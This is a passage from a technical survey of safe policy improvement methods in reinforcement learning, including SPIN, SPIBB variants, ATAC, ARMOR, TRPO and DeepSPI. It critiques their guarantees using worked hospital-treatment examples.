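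Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, require the new policy to be at least as good as the old one in a future episode. This is impossible if the environment can change arbitrarily. They first consider limiting how much the environment changes from one episode to the next. If transition probabilities change by at most ε_P in L1 distance and expected rewards by at most ε_R, any policy's return changes by at most

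γR_max/(1 − γ)² · ε_P + ε_R/(1 − γ)

per episode. They show that this bound is tight. At γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, a change of only 0.001 in the transition probabilities allows the return to move by 0.38 with each patient. After a hundred patients, that covers almost the whole scale.

They therefore make an assumption about the return itself. In episode i, the return of a policy π is

φ(i)·w + noise,

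where φ(i) is a fixed list of functions of time, such as sine and cosine waves, and w is an unknown list of weights that may differ between policies. The noise must average zero and be independent between episodes. Assuming a stationary environment amounts to using a constant as the only function. The assumption rules out sudden jumps, such as the arrival of a new strain. Because the list of functions stays the same however long the record grows, it also implies a lasting pattern, such as a seasonal cycle. In addition, the changes must not result from the policy's own actions, so the method would not cover resistance that spreads because doctors prescribe the drug.

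SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode. It fits a curve with weights w to these estimates by least squares and extends it to the future episode. It estimates the forecast's uncertainty with the wild bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the signs of the fitting errors at random and refits the curve. SPIN adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's, with half the permitted failure probability assigned to each bound. Like HCPI, it searches for the candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another. The forecast intervals have the stated coverage only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

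Comparing a lower bound with an upper bound is needlessly strict here too, because SPIN could forecast the difference between the two returns directly.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests vary with the season. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method did worse than the baseline; the permitted rate was 5 per cent. The speed at which interests change ranges from 0 (no change) to 3.

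| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The ordinary safety test failed most often when change was slow, because slow changes leave the estimates looking precise. Fast changes make the returns vary so much that the test seldom passes and the baseline stays in use. A hospital should therefore not dismiss a trend just because it is gradual.

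Allowing for change leads to a smaller improvement when nothing is changing. At speed 0, SPIN improved on the baseline by 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. At speed 1, SPIN improved on it by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary test. In a second simulation, of insulin dosing for diabetes, SPIN kept its failure rate near 5 per cent even though the returns did not always follow the assumed form. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how SPIN would handle sudden breaks.

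### More than one outcome that matters

A policy can raise survival while causing more side effects. Combining the two in a weighted sum does not prevent this, because a large gain in one can offset a loss in the other. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose how to weight the objectives, but requires that no single return falls below the baseline's by more than the margin.

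Their algorithm starts from Soft-SPIBB and keeps its budget for changes at uncertain state-action pairs. For each reward, it also requires the new policy's average advantage in every state to be at least zero. This advantage is the estimated value of the new policy's actions minus that of the baseline's. All these constraints are linear in the action probabilities, so the algorithm can solve a linear program for each state.

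Suppose a condition has three treatments, with plenty of data on each, so that the budget plays no part.

| Treatment | Survival value | Side-effect value | Baseline probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 70 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| C | 80 | −6 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Average under the baseline | 67.5 | −2.75 | | |
| Average under the new policy | 73.5 | −2.75 | | |

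Treatment C has the highest survival value and the highest sum of the two values, but giving it to everyone would more than double side effects. The constrained policy mixes B and C to raise survival as much as possible without increasing side effects. The constraint applies in each state separately, so the hospital cannot accept slightly more side effects in one condition to get far fewer in another, even though total side effects would be no worse.

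Satija and colleagues state that the bound from the first Soft-SPIBB theorem, εV_max/(1 − γ), holds for every return at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding rewards has little effect on the guarantee, because their number appears only inside a logarithm. But the proof has the same fault that Scholl and colleagues found in that theorem. Their repair, which uses averages of recorded returns, would presumably work here too.

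The experiments used 100 random grids with a goal and scattered pits, where one reward measured progress to the goal and the other counted steps in pits. The permitted failure rate was 10 per cent. Maximising the weighted sum often made one return worse, whatever the dataset size. With the advantage constraints but no budget, failures were frequent on small datasets and rarer on larger ones. The full method failed less than 10 per cent of the time, as did a version of HCPI that tests each reward separately at δ/d, where d is the number of rewards. With tuned settings, the full method improved the policy more than HCPI did from the same data.

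They also used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The first reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The second was −10 for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in that state, so it measured how scarce the data were more than harm to patients. Maximising survival alone gave an estimated survival return of 97.7, compared with 64.8 for the doctors, but doubled the use of rare treatments. With the same weights, the constrained policy reached 66.1 without using rare treatments more often than the doctors did.

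These survival figures deserve little trust. Ignoring the discount, 97.7 corresponds to about 99 per cent of patients surviving, compared with 82 per cent under the doctors. Satija and colleagues warn that the estimates are only a proxy and that the policies are not ready for use. The policies' recommendations are more informative. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors usually give no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy that maximised survival alone recommended them in 562 of these states, while the constrained policy with equal weights did so in 93. However, maximising the equally weighted sum without the constraints also satisfied both limits, so the second reward may explain more of this difference than the constraints do.

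### A baseline that is itself dangerous

If the old protocol sends 10 per cent of patients into a state that the hospital wants to prevent, a new one that sends 9 per cent passes every comparison with it. SPIBB also repeats the old protocol's dangerous actions wherever data are scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) instead lets the user set an absolute limit for each safety requirement. An episode ends at the first violation, which counts as 1, so the expected total is roughly the probability of a violation. The method collects new data after each update, so it does not solve the problem for a fixed dataset.

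The shield of Galesloot and colleagues, which removes risky actions before SPIBB begins, does work from a fixed record. Its interval for each transition probability has a half-width of

√( log(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

where N is the number of observations of the state-action pair and δ_T is the total failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. The user sets a permitted risk θ, and the shield blocks every action whose worst-case chance of leading to a target state before an unsafe one is not above 1 − θ.

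The user must label the target and unsafe states, because a shield cannot protect patients from a danger that nobody has labelled. The user must also know which transitions are possible, because otherwise any rarely observed action might lead straight to an unsafe state.

With the chosen probability, every action that passes has a true chance of at least 1 − θ of leading to a target before an unsafe state, provided that the safest available actions follow it. The guarantee therefore covers each action, but not the total risk of a policy made up of such actions. Suppose a patient can be discharged safely on any day, or receive a treatment that has a 10 per cent risk of an unsafe state and otherwise changes nothing. At θ = 0.2 the treatment passes every day, because its risk is 10 per cent if discharge follows. But a policy that gives it ten days in a row has a 65 per cent chance of reaching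 the unsafe state. Galesloot and colleagues state that they ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable.

Combining the shield with SPIBB involves removing the blocked actions from the baseline and dividing their probability equally among the others. If a baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the third, the shielded baseline takes the first two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original. Because the unshielded baseline collected the data, SPIBB's proof no longer applies to the improvement, even relative to the shielded baseline.

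The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes, and meeting this assumption takes a fair amount of data. In a problem with 400 possible transitions and a total failure probability of 0.1, a treatment that can lead directly to an unsafe state needs about 113 observations to pass at θ = 0.2, even if none of them led to one. If a tenth of them did, it needs about 450. If no action passes in a state, the method allows the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as safe, and the theorem does not apply.

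The shield helped most on small datasets, so this fallback rule probably accounts for part of its measured benefit. Only unsafe states carried negative rewards in the four benchmarks, so a negative average return meant that a policy sometimes reached one. The shielded methods' average returns stayed above zero in three benchmarks but started slightly below zero in the random environments, where many actions risked ending in one of five traps. A positive average does not rule out visits to unsafe states, because positive rewards elsewhere can outweigh the negative ones.

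The shielded baseline sometimes performed worse with more data. The intervals narrow as observations accumulate, so at a fixed θ the shield allows more actions, including some of the baseline's riskier ones. Galesloot and colleagues chose θ to work well on small datasets. A hospital whose records keep growing would have to lower θ over time to keep blocking the same actions.

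## Large state spaces and neural networks

Most of the methods so far begin by counting how often each action occurred in each state. This works when thousands of patients fall into a few dozen conditions. But if the hospital describes each patient by ten laboratory values, sorting each value into five levels gives about 9.8 million conditions, and with exact measurements no two patients share a state. Every count is then 0 or 1, so SPIBB with any threshold above 1 returns the baseline, however many patients the record holds. Coarser categories would raise the counts, but they would hide differences between patients that may matter.

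The theorems also become useless when the state space is large. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) point out in *Deep SPI* that the count SPIBB's theorem requires grows linearly with the number of states. The Atari console, whose games are a common test for learning algorithms, has 128 bytes of memory and therefore 2^1024 possible states, so the required count would have more than 300 digits.

A neural network replaces the table of values with a function that computes an action's value from the measurements. Adjusting the function to fit one patient also changes its predictions for similar patients, so the network can learn from states that never recur. The hospital then needs another way to tell which actions its data support.

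### Counting similar states

Laroche and colleagues adapted SPIBB to DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that trains a network to predict the action values Q(s,a). For each recorded transition from s to s' with reward r, ordinary DQN moves its prediction towards r + γ max Q(s',a'). The maximum assumes that the policy will next take the action with the highest predicted value, however little evidence there is for that prediction. SPIBB-DQN moves the prediction towards

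r + γ Σ_{a' in B} π_b(a'|s')Q(s',a') + γ ( Σ_{a' not in B} π_b(a'|s') ) · max_{a' not in B} Q(s',a'),

where B is the set of bootstrapped actions in s'. In the earlier example with four actions, DQN would value the next state at 4.0 and SPIBB-DQN at 3.0. If the state space is finite and a table stores the values, repeating this update leads to exactly the values that strict SPIBB computes from P̂.

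To decide which actions belong to B, the algorithm uses a pseudo-count, which adds up the similarity of all recorded transitions with the same action:

Ñ(s,a) = Σ_{i: a_i = a} max( 0, 1 − d(s,s_i) ),

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance between two states. A recorded patient in exactly the same state adds 1, one at a distance of 0.4 adds 0.6, and one at a distance of 1 or more adds nothing.

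The test problem was a simulated helicopter with two position coordinates between 0 and 1, two speeds between −1 and 1, and nine possible thrusts. A flight ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter goes too fast. Otherwise it ends when the helicopter leaves the area, with a reward between −1 and 10 that is higher the closer the helicopter is to a target corner. The baseline was a DQN trained only partway in the simulator, with some randomness added to its choices.

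On datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline. With 10,000 transitions, its mean performance was −0.5 and its 10%-CVaR was the worst possible. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's mean with thresholds of 1 or more, and its 10%-CVaR with thresholds of 8 or more. DQN with the penalties of the reward-adjusted MDP stayed far below the baseline at every setting tried. When Laroche and colleagues reduced the noise in the helicopter's movements, the baseline improved, which left less room for SPIBB-DQN to improve on it.

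Each of these results comes from 300 runs but only 20 datasets, with 15 networks trained on each dataset. The worst 10 per cent of runs could therefore all come from two unlucky datasets. Even if none of the 20 datasets had led to a policy worse than the baseline, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

### What the pseudo-count does to the proof

SPIBB's safety proof has one probabilistic step, which requires N∧ recorded outcomes of the same action in the same state. A pseudo-count combines outcomes from different states, so their average can be wrong however many there are. Suppose 10,000 helicopter transitions were spread evenly over all states and actions. A state in the middle of the state space would have a pseudo-count of about 190 for each action, far above any threshold in the experiment. Yet an average of only about 0.14 recorded transitions with that action would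 be within a distance of 0.1 of the state, so usually there would be none.

The distance must also reflect how similar states are. It does in the task Laroche and colleagues chose, but a hospital could change its pseudo-counts by recording potassium in different units. Computation time is another limit. Computing the pseudo-counts for 10,000 transitions took about 20 minutes, and the time grows with the square of the dataset's size, so a million transitions would take more than four months by the same method.

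The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy in the permitted class, which training a network does not guarantee. In preliminary runs on a single dataset, ordinary DQN produced very different policies depending only on the random seed, while SPIBB-DQN was stable with thresholds of 4 or more. SPIBB-DQN still keeps the baseline's probabilities for actions with low pseudo-counts, which plausibly explains its good results, but there is no proven limit on how far its policy can fall below the baseline.

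When there are very many discrete states, computing time can become a limit before the amount of data does. SPIBB computes a policy for every state in advance. The algorithm in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) computes it only for the current state, such as a patient's condition today. It simulates many possible futures from that state in the estimated model, concentrating on the actions that have done best so far. The search obeys SPIBB's constraint in every simulated state.

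As the number of simulations grows, the policy from tree search converges to SPIBB's, so SPIBB's theorem applies in the limit. Stopping the search early adds an error that the theorem doesn't cover. Tree search also needs the same counts as SPIBB, so a patient whose condition isn't in the record still gets the baseline treatment.

### Choosing the policy with the best worst-case advantage

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces ATAC, an algorithm that works without counts. ATAC evaluates each policy with a critic, a function f(s,a) that estimates the policy's action values. Many such functions fit a limited dataset about equally well. Among these, ATAC uses the one that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline, and it searches for the policy that does best when evaluated this way. Cheng and colleagues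 call this relative pessimism.

It rests on the performance difference lemma, which expresses the difference between two policies' returns through the action values of one and the states visited by the other. The exact formula behind Soft-SPIBB is one version, with the baseline's action values and the new policy's states. Exchanging the two policies gives

ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π_b, P*) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E_b[ Q_π(s,π) − Q_π(s,a) ],

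where E_b averages over the states and actions of the baseline, Q_π holds the new policy's true action values, and Q_π(s,π) is their average over the actions π would take in s. This version suits a fixed record because the baseline's states and actions are the recorded ones. Only Q_π is unknown.

ATAC therefore puts the critic f in place of Q_π. It measures two quantities:

L(π,f) = E_b[ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ], the new policy's apparent advantage, and

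E(π,f) = E_b[ ( f(s,a) − r(s,a) − γ E[f(s',π)] )² ], the critic's inconsistency with the recorded rewards and transitions.

The critic minimises L + βE, and the policy maximises the resulting L. A small β lets the critic be very pessimistic, while a large β makes it fit the data closely.

With unlimited data, the policy that solves this game is at least as good as the baseline for every β ≥ 0. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true action values of every candidate policy. These values have zero inconsistency, so the critic's minimum for a policy is at most that policy's true advantage (times 1 − γ). The proof also assumes that the baseline is a candidate policy. The baseline's apparent advantage over itself is zero under any critic. The best policy's apparent advantage is therefore at least zero, so its true advantage is too.

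This is nearly the argument for minimising robust baseline regret, except that the adversary chooses a value function instead of a transition model, which makes its problem easier. Finding the worst transition model for a comparison is NP-hard because the same model determines the value of both policies, whereas ATAC's critic evaluates only the new policy. If the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features, finding the worst one is a least-squares problem. However, ATAC requires data collected by the baseline.

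The claim holds "for every β" only with unlimited data, as the two-dose example shows. In that example's record, two patients took the double dose and both recovered. With values limited to between 0 and 1, solving the game for this record gives the following policies.

| β | Patients given the double dose | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.597 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.585 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.48 |
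| 300 | 100% | 0.30 |

With unlimited data, the recorded rates would be 0.6 and 0.3, and no value of β would lead to more double doses. At β = 0, the recorded outcomes have no effect on the critic, and the algorithm imitates the baseline. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it gradually, testing each policy in use. That is sensible for a website, but the hospital in the example would find out that β was too high only after the policy had harmed patients.

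They tested a neural-network version on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets, mostly of simulated robot movements, and report that it consistently outperformed the leading methods of the time. In one problem it beat the policy that collected the data for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while a method that maximises the worst-case return without reference to a baseline worked only in a narrow range. The plots show the quartiles of ten runs, which is good evidence that β needs little tuning but does not test a guarantee that is allowed to fail in only 5 per cent of cases.

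### The same game with transition models

ARMOR, the algorithm of Bhardwaj and colleagues, uses the same game, but with transition models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Unlike the argument for ATAC, its guarantee covers finite datasets and baselines that did not collect the data, provided that the permitted loss of fit, α, is at least a constant times log(|M|/δ), where |M| is the number of models in the class. The fit is the total log-probability of the recorded transitions plus a term for the rewards.

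This α is far too large to be useful for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 models, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the record has a million transitions, the adversary can use a model under which each recorded transition is, on average, several billion times less likely than under the best-fitting model. Such a set excludes almost nothing, so the exact solution would be safe but would hardly ever depart from the baseline, making it useless to the hospital.

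The neural network version replaces the limit α with a penalty for poor fit, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that it performed about as well as the best methods on D4RL and improved on the baseline over a broad range of penalties, even where the data did not cover the baseline.

### Small steps with fresh data

If a hospital can collect new records after each change, it can also change the policy only slightly and then measure again. An action's advantage is its value under the baseline minus the baseline's average value in that state. By the version of the performance difference lemma behind Soft-SPIBB, the difference between the two policies' returns is the sum over states s of the new policy's average advantage, weighted by the new policy's discounted visits d(s). The hospital can estimate the advantages from the baseline's record, but it doesn't know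 d before trying the new policy. If the new policy is close to the baseline, the baseline's visits are a good substitute.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. At every step, the updated policy follows a candidate with probability α and the baseline otherwise. The gain is at least

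(α/(1 − γ)) · ( Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ).

Here Ā is the candidate's average advantage over the states the baseline visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its advantage in any state. The expected gain grows in proportion to α. The error from using the baseline's state visits instead of the new policy's grows with α², because the new policy must depart from the baseline once to reach different states and again for its choices there to matter. A small enough step is therefore safe if Ā is positive.

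The safe steps are very small. With γ = 0.95, Ā = 0.1 and ε = 1, following the candidate all the time would appear to raise the return by 2. The guaranteed gain is largest at α ≈ 0.0013, where it is about 0.0013. Above α = 0.0028, no gain is guaranteed. The hospital would follow the candidate in roughly one decision in 750, collect new data, and repeat many hundreds of times.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the bound to policies that are not mixtures. The gain is at least the gain predicted with the baseline's visits, minus

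4γε'α² / (1 − γ)²,

where ε' is the largest absolute advantage of any action and α is now the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, which is half the L1 distance. At γ = 0.95 this penalty is 1,520ε'α². Since it would again force tiny steps, the practical algorithm drops it and limits the average distance between successive policies to a value that the user sets. PPO (proximal policy optimization), its widely used successor, removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a chosen percentage. Both usually train stably, but the bound covers neither as people use them.

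This approach needs new data. Laroche and colleagues note that methods of this kind, when run on a fixed dataset, end up at the optimal policy for the estimated model. In the two-dose example, each small step would give the double dose to a few more patients. Without new records, the two lucky recoveries would remain the only evidence about the double dose, and the steps would continue until every patient received it.

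### Tying the step to a world model's errors

Delgrange and colleagues combine small policy updates with a world model. One network, the encoder, compresses each state into a short description, and other networks predict the next description and the reward. They identify two ways such a model can lead to a bad update. First, the model may be wrong about states that the current policy rarely visits, because errors there barely affect its average accuracy. Second, the encoder may give two states the same description because they turn out equally well under the current policy. For example, two kinds of infection might respond equally well to the present drug, while a new drug cures the common kind but is dangerous for the rare one. An encoder trained on the hospital's records is likely to give both infections the same description, and the model will then predict that the new drug is better for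 both.

Their theorem limits the damage from the first problem by limiting how much any action's probability may rise. If D is the largest factor by which it does, the true improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the world model minus

ζ = H · ( L_R/γ + K·L_P ) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ).

H is the average episode length under the current policy. L_R and L_P are the average errors in the predicted rewards and next descriptions, and K measures how quickly values can change from one description to another. The encoder must stay fixed during the update.

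These are averages over the states that the current policy visits, so the theorem needs no minimum count for each state-action pair. The condition D < 1/γ makes this possible. A sequence of t actions can become at most Dᵗ times as likely under the new policy, while its weight in the return shrinks as γᵗ. When Dγ is below 1, errors in rarely visited regions cannot grow faster than discounting reduces them.

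At γ = 0.95, D must stay below 1.053, so one update may raise the share of patients given a particular dose from 1 per cent to at most 1.05 per cent. Suppose D = 1.02, episodes last 20 steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the model predicts them perfectly, and the set of descriptions is finite, so K can be 40. Then ζ is about 42,000 times L_P. To bring ζ down to 1, the predicted probabilities of the next description may be off by only 0.00002 on average, measured by total variation distance. The theorem uses the true average errors, and a version in the appendix accounts for estimating them from samples.

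The DeepSPI algorithm modifies PPO by subtracting the model's prediction errors from the advantage, inside the part of the objective that limits the step. Adding the errors as a separate term would let the encoder change freely, and each change to the encoder also changes the policy. DeepSPI's approach discourages large changes in the policy, but Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that strictly enforcing the limit is much harder.

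The DeepSPI experiments include a small maze designed around the problem of a network giving different states the same description. Two corridors end in cells where moving right earns the same reward, but moving up is very good in one and disastrous in the other. PPO's network gave the two cells the same description, and PPO reached a return of about 4.8 by always moving right. DeepSPI learned to tell the cells apart and reached about 8.

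On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than both PPO and a version of PPO with the prediction errors as a separate term. It also predicted transitions more accurately than that version. A variant that trained the policy only on trajectories generated by the world model made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the other methods. This variant is the closest to the theorem's setting, where the improvement is computed in the model.

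Delgrange and colleagues claim too much when they write that DeepSPI performs well while retaining theoretical guarantees. They used the default settings of a standard PPO implementation, which for Atari are usually γ = 0.99 and a step limit of 10 per cent. At that γ, the theorem allows a step limit of only 1 per cent. The results are also limited to scores and prediction errors, which don't show how often an update made the policy worse.

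### Repeated steps on the same record

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, study small steps without fresh data. They start from TD3+BC, an offline method that trains a policy to choose actions with a high estimated value while penalising their distance from the recorded ones. A coefficient T sets how far the policy may move. Their method divides T among several policies trained in sequence. The first stays close to the recorded actions, and each later one stays close to its predecessor. (They use "SPI" for a single step of this kind, not for safe policy improvement.)

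The table compares one step with four steps on nine D4RL problems in which simulated robots learn to walk or run. A combination of problem and T counts as a failure if its mean score over four runs is below 20. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to an expert.

| Total step T | Mean score, one step | Mean score, four steps | Failures, one step | Failures, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 0% | 2% |
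| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 | 28% | 0% |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 | 67% | 38% |

Dividing the step makes the choice of T less critical, which helps a hospital that cannot tune it in a simulator. But it is not clear that the gain comes from keeping each policy close to the previous one. When the later policies were all kept close to the first instead, the average score was slightly higher, by 0.7 points. The value estimates may explain part of the gain, because they are trained on actions from the first policy, which stays closer to the data when there are four steps.

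More steps also lowered performance in some cases. With a different policy extraction method at T = 1.5, a single step kept a high score on expert data for two of the robots, while scores collapsed with longer sequences. This case matters most for safety because a new policy can improve only slightly on an expert baseline but can fall far below it.

Choi and colleagues prove a lower bound on improvement in the average estimated value of the policy's actions in the recorded states. The bound subtracts twice the largest error in that average and does not assume that the error is small. It also does not cover the change in which states the policy visits, which is the reason conservative policy iteration needs such small steps. The results therefore show which settings work well on these problems but give no assurance about a particular baseline.

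### SPIBB in game solving

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) applies SPIBB's constraint to computing strategies for games. It builds on the standard method, policy space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a growing collection of strategies for each player. In every round, PSRO finds a good mixture of each player's existing strategies, trains a best response for each player against the others' mixtures, and adds it to that player's collection. Each response needs its own simulated games, so the method requires a lot of simulation.

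Their alternative is to play one set of games with the current mixtures and train all the responses from that shared record. Learning each player's response is then an offline problem. The conservative version runs SPIBB with the player's current mixture as the baseline. This fits SPIBB's requirements unusually well because the baseline is known exactly and generated the data.

In Leduc poker, a small two-player card game, the conservative version came closer to an equilibrium than plain optimisation on the shared data. It stayed well behind standard PSRO, even though the experimenters tried thresholds from 0 to 50 in every round and kept the best one. They describe the result as an impractical upper bound on the method's performance. The results are averages over three runs.

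The most successful version dropped the constraint and added exploration. While collecting data, each player used the response still in training half the time. This came close to PSRO's accuracy with half as many training games. Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that exploring with probability δ moves the result away from equilibrium by at most 2δ times the range of payoffs. At δ = 0.5 this bound is the whole range, so the theorem does not explain the good result.

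A mistake in a hospital can harm a patient, but a bad response in a simulated game only wastes some computing time, and the next mixture can leave it out. If the algorithm never finds a good response, the final strategy is left with a weakness. Caution about rare actions therefore considerably weakens the final strategy in the poker experiments and has no safety benefit.
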